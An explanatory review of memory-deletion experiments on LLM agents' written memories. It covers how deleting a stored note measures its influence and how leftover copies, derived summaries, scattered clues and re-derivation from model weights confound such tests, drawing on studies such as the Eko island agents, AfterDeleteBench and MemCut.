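# Why deleting one memory entry can mislead: confounds in experiments on the written memories of AI agents

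## How a memory-deletion experiment works

A memory-deletion experiment tests whether a piece of stored text influences what an AI agent does. Researchers delete one note from an agent that keeps written notes, run the agent again, and compare its behaviour with that of a copy whose notes they left alone. They usually conclude that the note was driving the behaviour if the behaviour changes, and that it wasn't if the behaviour stays the same. Either conclusion can be wrong because of how agents write, store and reread their notes.

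### What an agent's memory consists of

The agents are large language models (programs that produce text in response to text) running inside software that lets them take actions such as opening files, executing commands and sending requests to other programs. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use does not change them. Within a session, the model works from its context, the text available to it when it acts, which includes its instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier steps. Each new session starts with a new context, so an agent with no other way to store information keeps nothing from earlier sessions. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, calls this property statelessness and links it to repeated reasoning errors.

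Developers give the agent a memory store, which is text that it keeps outside its weights and can read in later sessions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this step as moving continuity out of a temporary prompt and into a lasting record outside the model. An entry is any item in the store that someone could delete separately, such as a note, a log line or a summary.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a typical case. According to Anthropic's documentation, it has instruction files that people write and a separate directory of notes that the model writes for itself. The directory holds an index and one file per topic. At the start of each conversation, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is less, into the context. The model opens the topic files only when it needs them. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, also uses plain text files.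 Its *Memory overview* says that the model remembers only what it saves to disk, with "no hidden state".

Retrieval selects which entries go into the context. In Claude Code, a fixed rule loads the top of the index, and the model chooses which files to open. Other systems search the store and pick the entries whose wording best matches the request. An entry can influence a session only if some of its text reaches the context, and even then the model doesn't have to follow it. Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that the model may not comply with an instruction that is vague or conflicts with another.

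Agents ignore some of what they read. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience of agents in four memory frameworks, using 13 language models and nine test environments. The agents consistently depended on raw entries, which record what happened, but often disregarded or misread condensed entries, which are lessons and summaries drawn from those records. This happened even when the agents had no other stored experience to use. Finding a relevant note in an agent's context is therefore weak evidence that the note affected the agent's behavior, which is why an experiment is needed.

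### The deletion effect

Written memory is unusually easy to experiment on. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) compares it with memory in the brain. Researchers have recorded human neurons that become active just before a person recalls something, but they can rarely manipulate those same neurons. From a recording alone, they can't tell whether recall requires the signal, whether the signal can produce recall, or whether the two merely occur together. With a language model, researchers can change the stored text, leave the weights alone, and rerun the same task as often as they like.

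The basic quantity is a difference between two averages. Let S be the memory store, e one entry in it, and Y a score for each run, for example the number of towers an agent builds, or 1 if it postpones a task and 0 if it does not. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same store can lead to different behaviour from one run to the next, and a single run in each condition settles little. Writing Ȳ for the mean score over many runs, the deletion effect is

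Δ(e) = Ȳ(S) − Ȳ(S without e).

The runs with the entry in memory make up the intact arm, and the runs without it make up the deletion arm. The intact arm's average score minus the deletion arm's is the entry's leave-one-out effect, because all other entries stay in place. It is above zero when the entry raised the score and below zero when the entry lowered it. A null result means behaviour did not measurably change after the deletion, and a positive result means it changed in either direction.

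Removing the entry on purpose avoids a bias that arises when researchers use old logs to compare runs in which the agent happened to retrieve the entry with runs in which it did not. That comparison takes less work, but *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) explains why it misleads. The user's request affects both which entries the system retrieves and how well the agent does, so an entry that comes up mainly on hard requests will look harmful even if it helps.

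*Causal Memory Policy* also describes how deliberate deletion can make a useful entry look worthless. Deleting an entry can change the output only by changing what the system retrieves. If the system would never have retrieved the entry for the task being tested, both arms run under the same conditions and the difference between their outputs shrinks towards zero, just as it would for a worthless entry. For example, a rule about year-end accounts would fail a deletion test run on tasks set in June, and a developer who deleted it on that evidence would lose it permanently. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by recording what the system retrieves in the intact arm and drawing no conclusion about entries that never appear there.

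The simplest memory-deletion experiment removes a single fact. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), which presents an automated method for testing agent memory, uses the entry "Emma lives in Chicago". The tester deletes the entry and asks where Emma lives. If no other record of her residence remains, the correct response is that the agent doesn't know. The method also includes a comparison edit, in which the tester changes an unrelated part of the store instead. The correct answer is then still Chicago, and if the agent's answer changes anyway, something other than the loss of the fact is affecting it.

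### Necessary, sufficient, or relevant in content

Researchers use such edits to answer three questions, and a plain deletion answers only one of them. It shows whether the entry was necessary for the behaviour, given everything else in the store. If two entries record the same fact, deleting either one may not change the behaviour, even though the agent relies completely on that fact.

Whether the entry would have sufficed calls for the opposite procedure, which is to start from an empty store and add the entry alone:

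Ȳ(e alone) − Ȳ(empty store).

*ReplayLens* (2026), a study of how agents use the recorded outcomes of past decisions, cites a method called CAMEO that examines an entry both by itself and inside the full store. A related approach is to damage the memory and then restore part of it. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) applies this approach to robots, whose memory holds past observations instead of written notes. After a memory fault, the robot succeeded in 6 of 36 episodes. Restoring one component, an "anchor" that the system stores next to a window of 30 recent observations, raised this to 20, the same number as rebuilding the entire memory. An undisturbed robot succeeded in 26. Restoring the anchor alone therefore recovered as much as a full rebuild, which deleting the anchor could not have shown.

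The remaining question is whether the content of the entry mattered, as opposed to there being some entry in that place. To find out, researchers replace e with other text e′ and compute

Ȳ(S) − Ȳ(S with e′ in place of e).

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) applies this comparison to all of an agent's saved notes. The experiment stopped each run when the software first replaced the agent's context, after which the agent had to rely on what it had saved. The run then continued in three versions, one with the notes intact, one with the notes blank, and one with notes of the same length from a different task in the same environment. All three versions had the same task state, model, random sampling and other files. Averaged over four environments, blank notes cut the success rate by 14.1 percentage points and mismatched notes cut it by 11.5.

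If having any notes at all explained the agent's success, the mismatched notes should have preserved most of it, but they preserved very little. However, notes from the wrong task can also mislead the agent, so some of the 11.5-point difference may be harm they caused. The comparison also tests the notes as a whole, so it cannot show which ones mattered.

### The Eko experiments

The clearest published example of the method is *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026), by Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT. They gave a coding agent called Eko a body on a simulated island. Eko could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects by sending text commands, and it saw the island only as a list of objects and positions. It had no assigned goal. Thirteen copies, all running Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, spent 30 hours each on identical islands.

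Every hour the software ended the session and restored the island to its starting state, so only the files in the agent's workspace carried over. Two of these files served as memory. The episodic file was a log of events that the agent could add to but was instructed never to rewrite. The semantic file held techniques and beliefs, which the agent could revise freely. At the start of each session the software copied the entire semantic file into the context, along with a one-line summary of every event in the log. To see the details of an event, the agent had to open the log. Agents could also save programs in the workspace, and some saved many.

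Cloos and colleagues first tested the memory store as a whole by comparing 13 experienced agents with 13 newcomers, whose memory files were empty, on four one-hour tasks. Eight experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two newcomers. Experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on top of the Spire, the island's highest point, while newcomers averaged 3.5. The third task was to throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform, and more than half of the newcomers failed, compared with three experienced agents. The groups differed little on the fourth task, building the tallest single column, and two experienced agents did worse than every newcomer. Both groups had the same model and software, so the differences in their results had to come from the memory files.

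To find out which parts of the files were responsible, the researchers erased one piece of knowledge from each of three agents. Each edited agent and its unedited version then did every task five times, for a total of 120 one-hour runs.

Agent 2 lost its notes on what the paper calls rock-shattering. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two five-block towers, but throwing a certain rock hard enough produces more. With its notes intact the agent built six towers on average, and after the erasure it built two. Its scores on the other three tasks did not change, which suggests that the edit did not simply confuse the agent, since confusion would probably have lowered those scores too. A drop to two towers is also what we would expect if the agent had lost the technique, because the starting blocks are only enough for two.

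The notes deleted from Agent 1 described a throwing technique that the agents had discovered and the island's designers had not known about. A block thrown in mid-jump takes on the speed of the jump and flies much higher. Agent 1 landed a block on the Spire in 60 seconds with the notes and in 19 minutes without them. Yet deleting them improved its score for getting objects onto the Spire. Cloos and colleagues suggest that the agent fell back on placing objects by hand, which is slower but more reliable. Salehjahromi and colleagues list removing one memory without changing related knowledge among the things that nobody can yet do, in brains or in language models. Agent 1 is a small illustration of this difficulty, because removing a method also changes how often the agent uses the alternatives.

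Agent 7's notes contained the false claim that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that the agent should throw them instead. Deleting this entry significantly raised the height of the agent's tallest tower. The deletion effect here is negative, and the experiment has identified a harmful entry.

How much we can conclude from these results depends on how the researchers erased the knowledge. According to their appendix on the interventions, they removed all mentions of the chosen knowledge from both the semantic and the episodic file. In the notation above, they deleted a group of entries together and measured the joint effect, which addresses the risk that a lesson erased from one file survives in the other. The appendix does not mention the saved programs, which can also contain a technique. Agent 9, which was not one of the three, kept a script that fetches the rock and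 throws it at whatever speed the agent specifies, and rock-shattering requires only a fast enough throw. If Agent 2 had a similar script, it evidently did not help, because the agent ended up with two towers.

Agent 1's result is harder to interpret. It still landed a block within the hour, but the published figures do not show whether it rediscovered the mid-jump throw, found another way, or ran an old program.

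The study is also narrow, as its authors acknowledge. The five runs in each arm repeat the same edited files rather than drawing on five separate histories, so each result concerns one agent with one set of notes. So few runs can detect only large effects, such as the drop from six towers to two. A smaller change, or none, would have been much harder to interpret.

### An example to carry through: the Friday deployments

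In a hypothetical experiment, an agent manages a company's software deployments, which put new versions of the software into service. Its memory includes the note "Friday deployments fail because the backup job locks the database". When someone asks for a deployment on a Friday, the agent postpones it in 90% of runs. Researchers delete the note and repeat the test, and the agent now postpones the deployment in 85% of runs.

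The deletion effect is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, or five percentage points. Taken at face value, the note hardly matters. That may be correct: perhaps the agent would postpone Friday deployments whatever its notes contained. And with few runs, five points could be chance. But the same two percentages are compatible with an agent that relies heavily on what the note told it, and the sections that follow test these explanations:

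- The information survives elsewhere in the store, perhaps in a log line about a failed release; as *MemCut* (2026) shows for facts that rest on several links, a fact remains derivable until someone deletes all the evidence for at least one link.
- The model works the information out again, either from the common advice against Friday releases that it absorbed in training or by looking up the backup schedule.
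- What makes the agent cautious is having warnings in its store at all, whichever they are, and the other warnings are still there.
- The deletion leaves a visible gap, such as a numbered list that jumps from 6 to 8, and the agent postpones because its records look damaged.
- A second entry, for instance a rule against changes before a weekend, is enough to cause the postponement by itself and hides the effect of losing the first.
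- The note influences the agent only in combination with another entry, such as the one that gives the time of the backup, and that entry was missing from the context in most runs.
- Retrieval fills the vacant place in the context with an entry that it had previously passed over, and the newcomer also favours waiting.

A large effect would need the same scrutiny. If the rate had fallen to 20%, the reason might be that the agent lost the one fact that held it back. But the agent might also have lost a heading in the same entry that told it to consult the release calendar, or it might have stopped trusting the file because it looked tampered with.

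## Copies, summaries and clues that survive the deletion

In the Friday example, the researchers deleted the note about the backup job. Other entries, such as a log line or a monthly summary, may still have held the same information, and the agent could have kept relying on them.

Most of what we know about such leftovers comes from privacy research, where a user asks an assistant to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested mainstream memory systems on 50 long dialogues and 1,742 questions, and found that none of them reliably forgot what the user had asked them to forget. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found that researchers have concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving that state than on giving it up. A fact spreads through a memory store in the same ways in privacy work and in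 experiments, but an experimenter only needs to worry about traces that the agent could use during the test, whereas a privacy engineer has to treat any recoverable trace as a failure.

### How one fact ends up in several entries

The simplest reason a fact survives deletion is that it was stored more than once. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, describes a user who tells a chatbot that they live in Paris. When the chatbot confirms this, the chat history contains the fact twice. Products with several kinds of memory store further copies. When Ohrimenko removed a fact from the "Saved memories" of Microsoft's Copilot and told it to forget, Copilot still referred to the fact later because the original chat remained in its history.

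Agents also write new entries from old ones, and these may repeat the old entries' content. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) describes how a private fact can pass from a raw conversation into a summary, a search index, a linked document and a user profile.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much derived text an agent produces. They replayed five very long conversations from LoCoMo, a public test set, through a typical memory system. For each session, the system gave a small language model the new messages along with the three most similar entries it had derived earlier, and the model wrote a summary and up to eight facts. In total, it wrote 967 derived entries from 2,795 turns (single messages). The average derived entry had 167 turns in its ancestry, because each prompt could include older summaries, which had drawn on still older ones.

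An entry can be derived from a turn without repeating what the turn said. To measure how often entries do repeat it, the researchers planted 35 messages with invented secrets, such as a door code and the name of a building manager. The model copied the exact secret into a derived entry in 14 cases and mentioned its topic in 22. A larger model, tested on all ten LoCoMo conversations, copied 60 of 71 secrets exactly. Deleting only the original messages would therefore have left 40% of the secrets readable word for word with the first model and about 85% with the larger one. The higher figure is probably the better guide to current agents, which run on far more capable models than either of these.

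The files that store the entries can also contain copies of deleted text. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, an open-source memory system, writes the text of each deleted entry into a history table. They gave it six messages containing three secrets, then searched for entries about each secret and deleted every match. None of the remaining entries mentioned a secret, but the database files still contained all three. Backups and the unused parts of database files can also preserve deleted text. Whether these copies affect an experiment depends on what the agent can read. An agent that sees its memory only through mem0's search can't read the history table, but an agent that can run commands on the same computer might open the file. Researchers working with agents that can run commands should keep old versions of the store where the agent can't read them.

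Finally, some entries don't state the fact but let a reader infer it. A message about usually going for a run beside the Seine strongly suggests that its author lives in Paris. Often a reader can infer the fact only by combining several entries. These clues are the hardest leftovers to find because they may share no words with the deleted entry.

### Comparison with an agent that never had the information

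Both arms of a deletion experiment contain the same leftover copies, summaries and clues, so comparing the two arms can't reveal them. To detect them, researchers can compare the deletion arm with a never-exposed control, a matched agent whose history never contained the information. If the two behave differently, some trace of the information has survived the deletion.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) placed an invented code in an agent's memory, had the memory software compile a summary, and then deleted the record containing the code. They compared each agent with a twin whose history contained a neutral message instead of the code. The twin had the same model, settings and background records, and went through the same summary and deletion steps. The researchers then asked both agents for the code with one direct question.

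Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model in the study, reproduced the deleted code exactly in 136 of 200 cases. In a second set of 200, with unfamiliar kinds of code and new wording, it did so in 128. The never-exposed twins produced no correct codes in either set. The model also never recovered the code when the memory held raw entries but no summary, which suggests the code came from the summary.

This result is less surprising given that the "summary" was the text of all the records joined together, so it still contained the deleted record word for word. A real summary would lose some details. The experiment shows that an ordinary question is enough to bring out such a leftover, and that the comparison with a twin detects it.

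In a further experiment, the researchers split each code into a region, a mnemonic and a number, stored the three parts in separate, labelled entries, and supplied a public rule for joining them. A search for the complete code would have found nothing to remove. Three models (Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3) still rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the test set, while their never-exposed twins again scored zero. On one test set, Qwen reproduced 82% of codes from the parts but only 54% from an intact copy.

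Models don't always reconstruct information that is split across entries. In the main experiment, one type of code also had its parts scattered over several records, and none of the researchers' eight questioning strategies recovered any of those codes. Success may depend on whether the entries label the parts and whether the model has the rule for combining them.

Parts of an entry can also survive. When Saleh and colleagues withheld the number, no model produced a complete code, but Qwen still gave the region and the mnemonic in 93 of 104 replies on one test set. A score that counts only complete answers would treat these replies as successful forgetting. In the Friday example, a vague remnant such as "check the database before end-of-week releases" might be enough to make an agent wait.

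*AfterDeleteBench* has no agents that kept the record, so it can't tell us what share of the usable information the deletion removed. A memory-deletion experiment has such agents in its intact arm. With all three groups, the total effect of the exposure splits into a part that the deletion removed and a part that it left behind:

Ȳ(intact) − Ȳ(never exposed) = [Ȳ(intact) − Ȳ(deletion)] + [Ȳ(deletion) − Ȳ(never exposed)].

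In the Friday example, agents with intact memories postponed 90% of deployments, and agents with the entry deleted postponed 85%. If never-exposed agents postpone 30%, the exposure accounts for 60 percentage points. The deletion removed only 5 of them, so the other 55 come from something the agent still has. If never-exposed agents instead postpone 84%, the exposure hardly mattered, and the null result was right.

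The control is harder to build for an agent that writes its own memory. Saleh and colleagues assembled their memories by a fixed procedure, so they could swap one message and keep everything else the same. But an agent that never experienced the failed Friday deployment might have written different notes for weeks afterwards. Researchers would have to replay its history without the failure, preferably several times, because the notes will also vary by chance. Even then, the remaining 55 points may reflect both surviving copies of the fact and habits the agent picked up after the failure, such as a general rule about testing releases.

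An agent in the deletion arm can also put the deleted information back into memory. *AfterDeleteBench* tested this with agents that had just recovered a code. The software saved the recovered code to memory in some runs but not in others, and the researchers then asked for the code in a new session. Qwen gave the correct code in 76 of 76 cases when the software had saved it and in 64 of 76 when it had not. The other two models showed smaller differences, in both directions. An experiment that runs over several sessions should therefore return the memory store to its state just after the deletion before each session, or at least check what the agent has written since.

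### Correct answers that the scoring program missed

Saleh and colleagues nearly reported that two of their models, Mistral and Phi-3, forgot perfectly, because both scored zero when first tested. The instructions were to put the answer inside a nested field, but the scoring program read only the top level of the reply. The researchers hadn't kept the replies from those runs, so they tested new cases and kept everything. Under the old instructions, both models again scored zero on the first of two test sets, although Mistral's replies contained the correct code in 77 of 104 cases and Phi-3's in 78. Once the instructions matched the scoring program, the scores were 72% and 75%.

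The same fault could reverse the direction of an effect. Saving the recovered code raised Qwen's score in the new session from 64 to 76 out of 76 when the instructions matched, but appeared to lower it from 72 to 55 when they didn't, even though every reply in both conditions contained the code.

In a deletion experiment, a scoring fault that affects both arms equally will shrink the difference between them and may produce a null result. It can also make a check on the deletion arm show no trace of the fact when the agent still knows it. Reading a sample of the raw replies is an easy way to catch such a fault.

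### Clues that imply the fact together

*AfterDeleteBench* had one set of parts for each code. In an ordinary store, there may be many combinations of entries from which a reader could infer the same fact. *MemCut* gives an exact condition for removing it. A sufficient set is a group of entries that together imply the fact and would no longer do so if any member were missing. Let D be the set of disclosures, meaning entries that state the fact outright, and X the set of entries that someone deletes. The deletion removes the fact from the store if

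D ⊆ X, and X ∩ C ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set C.

X must contain every disclosure and at least one entry from each sufficient set. The minimal cut is the smallest group of entries whose deletion leaves every sufficient set incomplete.

Suppose that the deployment agent's store contains the deleted note and four other relevant entries:

- a: "The full backup runs every Friday afternoon."
- b: a calendar that lists a full backup on each Friday of the month.
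- c: "Deployments fail during a full backup because it locks the database."
- d: a log line from a Tuesday, when someone had started a full backup by hand and a release failed on the locked database.

No single entry contains the fact that Friday deployments fail. Entries a and b each give the day of the backup, and c and d each give its effect. An agent can infer the fact from one entry of each kind, so the sufficient sets are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}.

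Deleting the note and entry a leaves {b, c} and {b, d}. Deleting c as well still leaves {b, d}, so a researcher could remove the note and half of the clues without removing the fact. Deleting a and b breaks all four sets, and so does deleting c and d. Each of these pairs is a minimal cut. The deletions must remove every entry that supports one step of the inference, so if two deletions are split between the steps, the fact can still be inferred.

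*MemCut* applies this condition to 456 invented secrets. Each secret and its clues were planned by hand, phrased as dialogue by a language model, and placed in fifteen conversations averaging 2,893 turns. A typical secret has eight clues spread over eight sessions. These form about sixteen sufficient sets, but the minimal cut contains only three clues on average and never more than five. Depending on the secret, the reader must combine facts about one person or firm, follow a chain from one to another, add up values, or put events in order.

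In an initial check that the clues worked as intended, a model recovered 96% to 99% of the secrets from the combined clues. It recovered none from the single best clue, from a conversation without the disclosure and clues, or from the question alone. Like the never-exposed twins in *AfterDeleteBench*, these zeros rule out guessing and general knowledge.

The main experiment tested five memory designs, each with four language models. Two designs keep every turn verbatim and retrieve either single turns or whole sessions. The other three, MemoryBank, Nemori and LightMem, write summaries or narratives of the conversation. The authors compared three ways of deleting a secret. The first removes only the disclosure and everything derived from it. The second also removes the ten turns that rank highest in a search that uses the user's deletion request as the query. In the third, a language model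 picks the ten extra turns from the top twenty search results.

After each deletion, the researchers measured recovery in two ways. For native recovery, the model answered a question about the secret using whatever the system's own retrieval found. For residual recovery, the researchers gave the same model every surviving entry that traced back to the clues or the disclosure. The table gives the results for the store that retrieves single turns, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model.

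| What *MemCut* deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| The disclosure | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| The disclosure and the ten top-ranked turns | 22.6% | 60.1% |
| The disclosure and ten turns chosen by the model | 10.3% | 44.3% |

After the most thorough deletion, the assistant can answer only one question in ten (native recovery), but the store still contains enough evidence to recover 44% of the secrets (residual recovery). Native recovery alone therefore makes the deletion look more successful than it is. The gap is widest for secrets that depend on a chain of people and firms. Deleting only the disclosure left native recovery of these secrets at 18% and residual recovery at 99%. The clues name the right people but share few words with the question, so the search rarely finds them.

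Native recovery also depends heavily on how the system retrieves text. The two verbatim stores contain identical text, and both had residual recovery of 96% to 99% after the disclosure was deleted. Native recovery was 57% to 60% in the store that retrieves turns and 17% to 29% in the store that retrieves sessions. The session store had answered fewer questions even before the deletion, but a researcher who looked only at the agents' answers would still conclude that one agent had forgotten much more than the other.

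Asking the agent whether it remembers the deleted fact is therefore not a sufficient check. The task may trigger a different search from the question, and an agent that can open files or search repeatedly may find clues that a single search misses. If behaviour doesn't change after the deletion and residual recovery is high, the agent may still have been using the fact. If behaviour does change despite high residual recovery, the agent may have depended on having the fact in one convenient entry, and the researchers haven't shown what it would do without the information.

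Secrets that require adding up values illustrate this last possibility. Deleting the disclosure lowered their residual recovery by 4 to 13 points even in the store that retrieves single turns, which held all the clues and had no summaries to lose. According to *MemCut*, the disclosure had stated the result, and without it the model had to do the calculation itself, which it did less reliably than it read a stated result. Deleting an entry can therefore change behaviour even when the model could still work out the deleted fact from what remains.

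*MemCut* doesn't measure how common such trails of clues are, because it plants them in every conversation. It leaves that question to studies of agents in real use. An agent that keeps ten short notes may have no sufficient sets beyond the note itself, while one with months of logs about the same system could have many.

### What wider deletions miss, and what else they remove

A researcher who suspects that other traces of a fact remain can erase every mention of it, as Cloos and colleagues did with Eko's techniques. This works well when the fact is described in distinctive words and someone reads the whole store. An automatic search for similar text is less dependable. Ohrimenko tested one on 20 invented users, each of whom had told a chatbot ten things about themselves and then asked it to forget one. With a fairly loose criterion for similarity, the chatbot could still answer 9% of questions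 about the deleted facts, and its accuracy on the facts it was supposed to keep fell from 100% to 86%. Loosening the criterion until the deletion was as thorough as with Ohrimenko's own method reduced accuracy on the facts it was supposed to keep to 25.8%.

That method, DeLLM, relies on closure, which means deleting an entry together with everything recorded as derived from it. The software logs which messages were in the context when the model wrote each reply. To delete a message, it also removes every reply written with that message in context, then every reply written with any of those replies in context, and so on. In a test with 100 invented users, accuracy on the deleted facts fell from 100% to 2.5%, close to the 1% that a chatbot without memory achieved by guessing, while accuracy on the other facts stayed at 100%. Closure also reduced recovery to zero in *AfterDeleteBench*, but Saleh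 and colleagues call this an idealised upper bound because their software had a complete record of where each summary came from.

Closure extends a deletion only to entries the agent derived from the deleted one. If the user mentions living in Paris and, separately, running beside the Seine, neither message derives from the other, so deleting one leaves the other in place. Likewise, if the agent observed a fact on two occasions, deleting one record leaves the other. In the Friday store, closure on the note wouldn't delete the backup schedule, the calendar or the log line.

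The method also depends on what the software counts as derived. Ameur and colleagues compared a strict rule, under which an entry derives from everything the model saw while writing it, with a looser one that records only the three most similar items as sources. Using the looser rule to forget the 35 planted secrets erased 56 items and left the topic of three secrets readable in summaries. The strict rule left nothing about the secrets readable but erased 526 items.

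An entry with f turns in its ancestry survives only if none of those turns is deleted. If someone deletes each turn with probability p, the entry survives with probability (1 − p)^f. With p = 0.01, that is about 96% for f = 4 and about 37% for f = 100. In the store with 967 derived entries, where the average f was 167, deleting a random 1% of turns erased 74.8% of the derived entries. When the same model wrote its notes from four turns at a time, without looking at earlier summaries, the loss was only 3.9% on the two conversations tested this way.

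An experimenter who deletes a note by strict closure may therefore also remove much of the agent's stored information about everything else, and a change in behaviour would be weak evidence of the note's effect. Ameur and colleagues measured this loss with questions whose supporting messages had all survived. In the larger model's store, deleting 1% of turns cut the average answer score from 27.8 to 13.8 on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answer. When the model rewrote the lost summaries from the surviving material, the score returned to 27.9. Rewriting is a good remedy in experiments too, but it gives the deletion arm newly worded summaries that the intact arm lacks. Researchers can avoid this difference by rewriting the same summaries in the intact arm, with the target entry still available.

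*Stashbird* (2026), a memory system that stores facts as a network of relations, records which episodes support each relation. When a user deletes an episode, the system removes only the relations that no other episode supports. This suits experiments on what one episode contributed, but not experiments on whether the agent relies on a fact, because a fact that another episode supports stays in the store.

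The remaining option is to delete at least one entry from every sufficient set. This is the right target in principle because it removes the fact without removing every related entry, but researchers first have to find the sets, which nobody has annotated outside a benchmark. *MemCut* describes one attempt. A user asks the assistant to forget that a firm the company hired belongs to the finance chief's wife. Seven clues support four steps: the company hired the firm, a certain woman owns it, she is married to a certain man, and he is the finance chief. Deleting both clues for any one step would suffice. But when the system searched for the user's request, the clues ranked 3, 14, 22, 36, 45, 53 and 141, among unrelated records that shared the request's wording. The model chose from the top twenty results and deleted both clues it found there, but they belonged to different steps, so the fact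 could still be inferred. The model removed both clues for one step, the marriage, only when it could choose from the top fifty.

Searching more widely lowered residual recovery more than deleting more did. On a subset of 144 secrets, raising the number of extra deletions from ten to twenty removed about ten more irrelevant turns per secret and lowered residual recovery by 1.4 points. Keeping ten deletions but choosing them from sixty search results instead of twenty lowered it by 12.5 points and removed one fewer irrelevant turn. Even then, 40% of the secrets remained recoverable. *MemCut* suggests following the people and firms named in the request from record to record, which would have reached a complete cut in the example above, but it doesn't test this as a way of deleting.

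Even a perfect minimal cut removes more than the fact. In the Friday store, deleting a and b leaves the agent without the backup schedule, which it may need for other jobs. Deleting c and d leaves it unaware that backups block releases on any day of the week. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* includes questions about information that should have survived each deletion, and an experiment can also check for this with tasks that depend on the neighbouring entries. When a fact has more than one minimal cut, researchers can also test each cut in a separate deletion arm. One agent might lose the note and the schedule, and another the note and the warnings about the lock. Their gaps differ, but neither agent can still infer that Friday deployments fail. If both stop postponing, losing that fact explains the change better than either set of gaps does.

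## Information the model recovers from its weights or surroundings

After researchers delete a minimal cut from the Friday store, the remaining entries no longer imply that Friday deployments fail, but the agent may still postpone Friday deployments. It could know about the risk from training, work it out during the task, or come across it in the company's systems. These are all forms of re-derivation, in which the model recovers the deleted information from outside the store. Like a leftover copy, re-derivation makes a null result more likely, but searching the store more thoroughly can't reveal it.

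### Recall, inference and rediscovery

Recall means that the model's weights already hold the information. Many software engineers avoid deploying on Fridays because they don't want to spend the weekend repairing a failed release, and a model trained on their writing will have learned this advice. An agent with an empty memory store might therefore postpone a Friday deployment too. It would do so without any information about the backup job, but a score that only counts postponements would be the same as if the agent had followed the note.

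Inference means the model works out the information from general knowledge and the details of the task. The request might mention that the release restructures a large table. The model could reason that this goes badly during a backup and that companies often run full backups before the weekend, and so suggest Monday instead.

Rediscovery means the agent finds the information by acting. It might open the scheduler's settings and see the backup job, or start the deployment and see it fail on the locked database.

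How much re-derivation hides depends on how often the agent would behave the same way without the note. Assume for simplicity that the note and the agent's other reasons work independently. The note, when present, prompts a postponement in a share p of runs, and the other reasons prompt one in a share q. The agent goes ahead only if neither does, so it postpones at a rate of 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) with the note and q without it. The deletion effect is the difference between the two:

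Δ(e) = p(1 − q).

With p = 1/3 and q = 0.85, the agent postpones in 90% of runs with the note and 85% without it, as in the Friday example. The note prompts a postponement in a third of the runs that include it, but deleting it lowers the rate by only five points because the agent would have postponed most of those deployments anyway.

If the note were about Tuesdays instead, q might be 0.10, because engineers have no comparable advice against deploying on a Tuesday. A note with the same p would then raise the rate from 10% to 40%, and deleting it would lower the rate by 30 points. The agent relies on the note equally in both versions, but deleting the note reveals this only in the Tuesday version. In practice, p may also differ between the versions, since a model might give more weight to a note that agrees with its training.

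If researchers change the backup day in the agent's note from Friday to Tuesday, they also have to move the backup job to Tuesday and build the agent's history around it. Otherwise, the agent's logs and the company's scheduler will contradict the note. These changes make the agent unlikely to recall or infer the day, but it could still rediscover it by opening the scheduler.

### Switching retrieval off

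One way to measure what the weights supply is to cut the model off from its store. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, did this with a model whose developers had trained it to look facts up in an external database instead of keeping them in its weights. Each fact in the database has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Geri Halliwell – Famous For – Spice Girls". The researchers asked about each fact in three conditions:

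- FULL: the fact is in the database and retrieval is on.
- DEL-ON: the fact is gone from the database and retrieval is on.
- DEL-OFF: the fact is gone from the database and retrieval is off.

The researchers deleted every version of the fact that used another name for its subject, relation or object, and checked that none remained. With retrieval off, the model can't reach the database, so DEL-OFF is a no-memory baseline and would be one even if the fact were still there.

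Let Y(f, c) be the model's answer about fact f in condition c, and o the correct answer. Leakage from the weights is

L(f) = 1 if Y(f, DEL-OFF) = o, and 0 otherwise.

Retrieval-mediated correctness is

R(f) = 1 if Y(f, DEL-ON) = o and Y(f, DEL-OFF) ≠ o, and 0 otherwise.

The averages of L and R add up to the residual, the share of deleted facts that the model got right in at least one of the two deletion conditions.

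Raeesi and Roed ran 12,228 deletions, using six ways of asking and thirteen databases. One was the database released with the model. They built the other twelve themselves, in four designs for each of three topics (countries, politicians and sports). Leakage was 0.11% overall, or about 14 correct answers, apparently on subjects that come up often in text. The residual varied much more:

| Database | Correct before deletion | Residual after deletion |
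|---|---|---|
| Released with the model | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Base: one entry per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias: facts stored under other names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision: similar entries with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise: reworded entries with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

Nearly all of the residual came through retrieval. In one Noise database, Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but the model found the answer in another entry, which gave the city as the seat of the Government of the United States. The model used a leftover copy of the fact rather than re-deriving it. Comparing only FULL and DEL-ON would have shown that some answers survived, but not whether they came from the database or the weights.

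The averages probably understate how much can survive. In three of the twelve custom databases, the model answered at most 1% of questions before the deletion, so a low residual there doesn't indicate forgetting. In the more informative Noise database on countries, the model's score, averaged over the six ways of asking, fell from 58% before the deletion to 36% after it, so about three-fifths of its performance survived.

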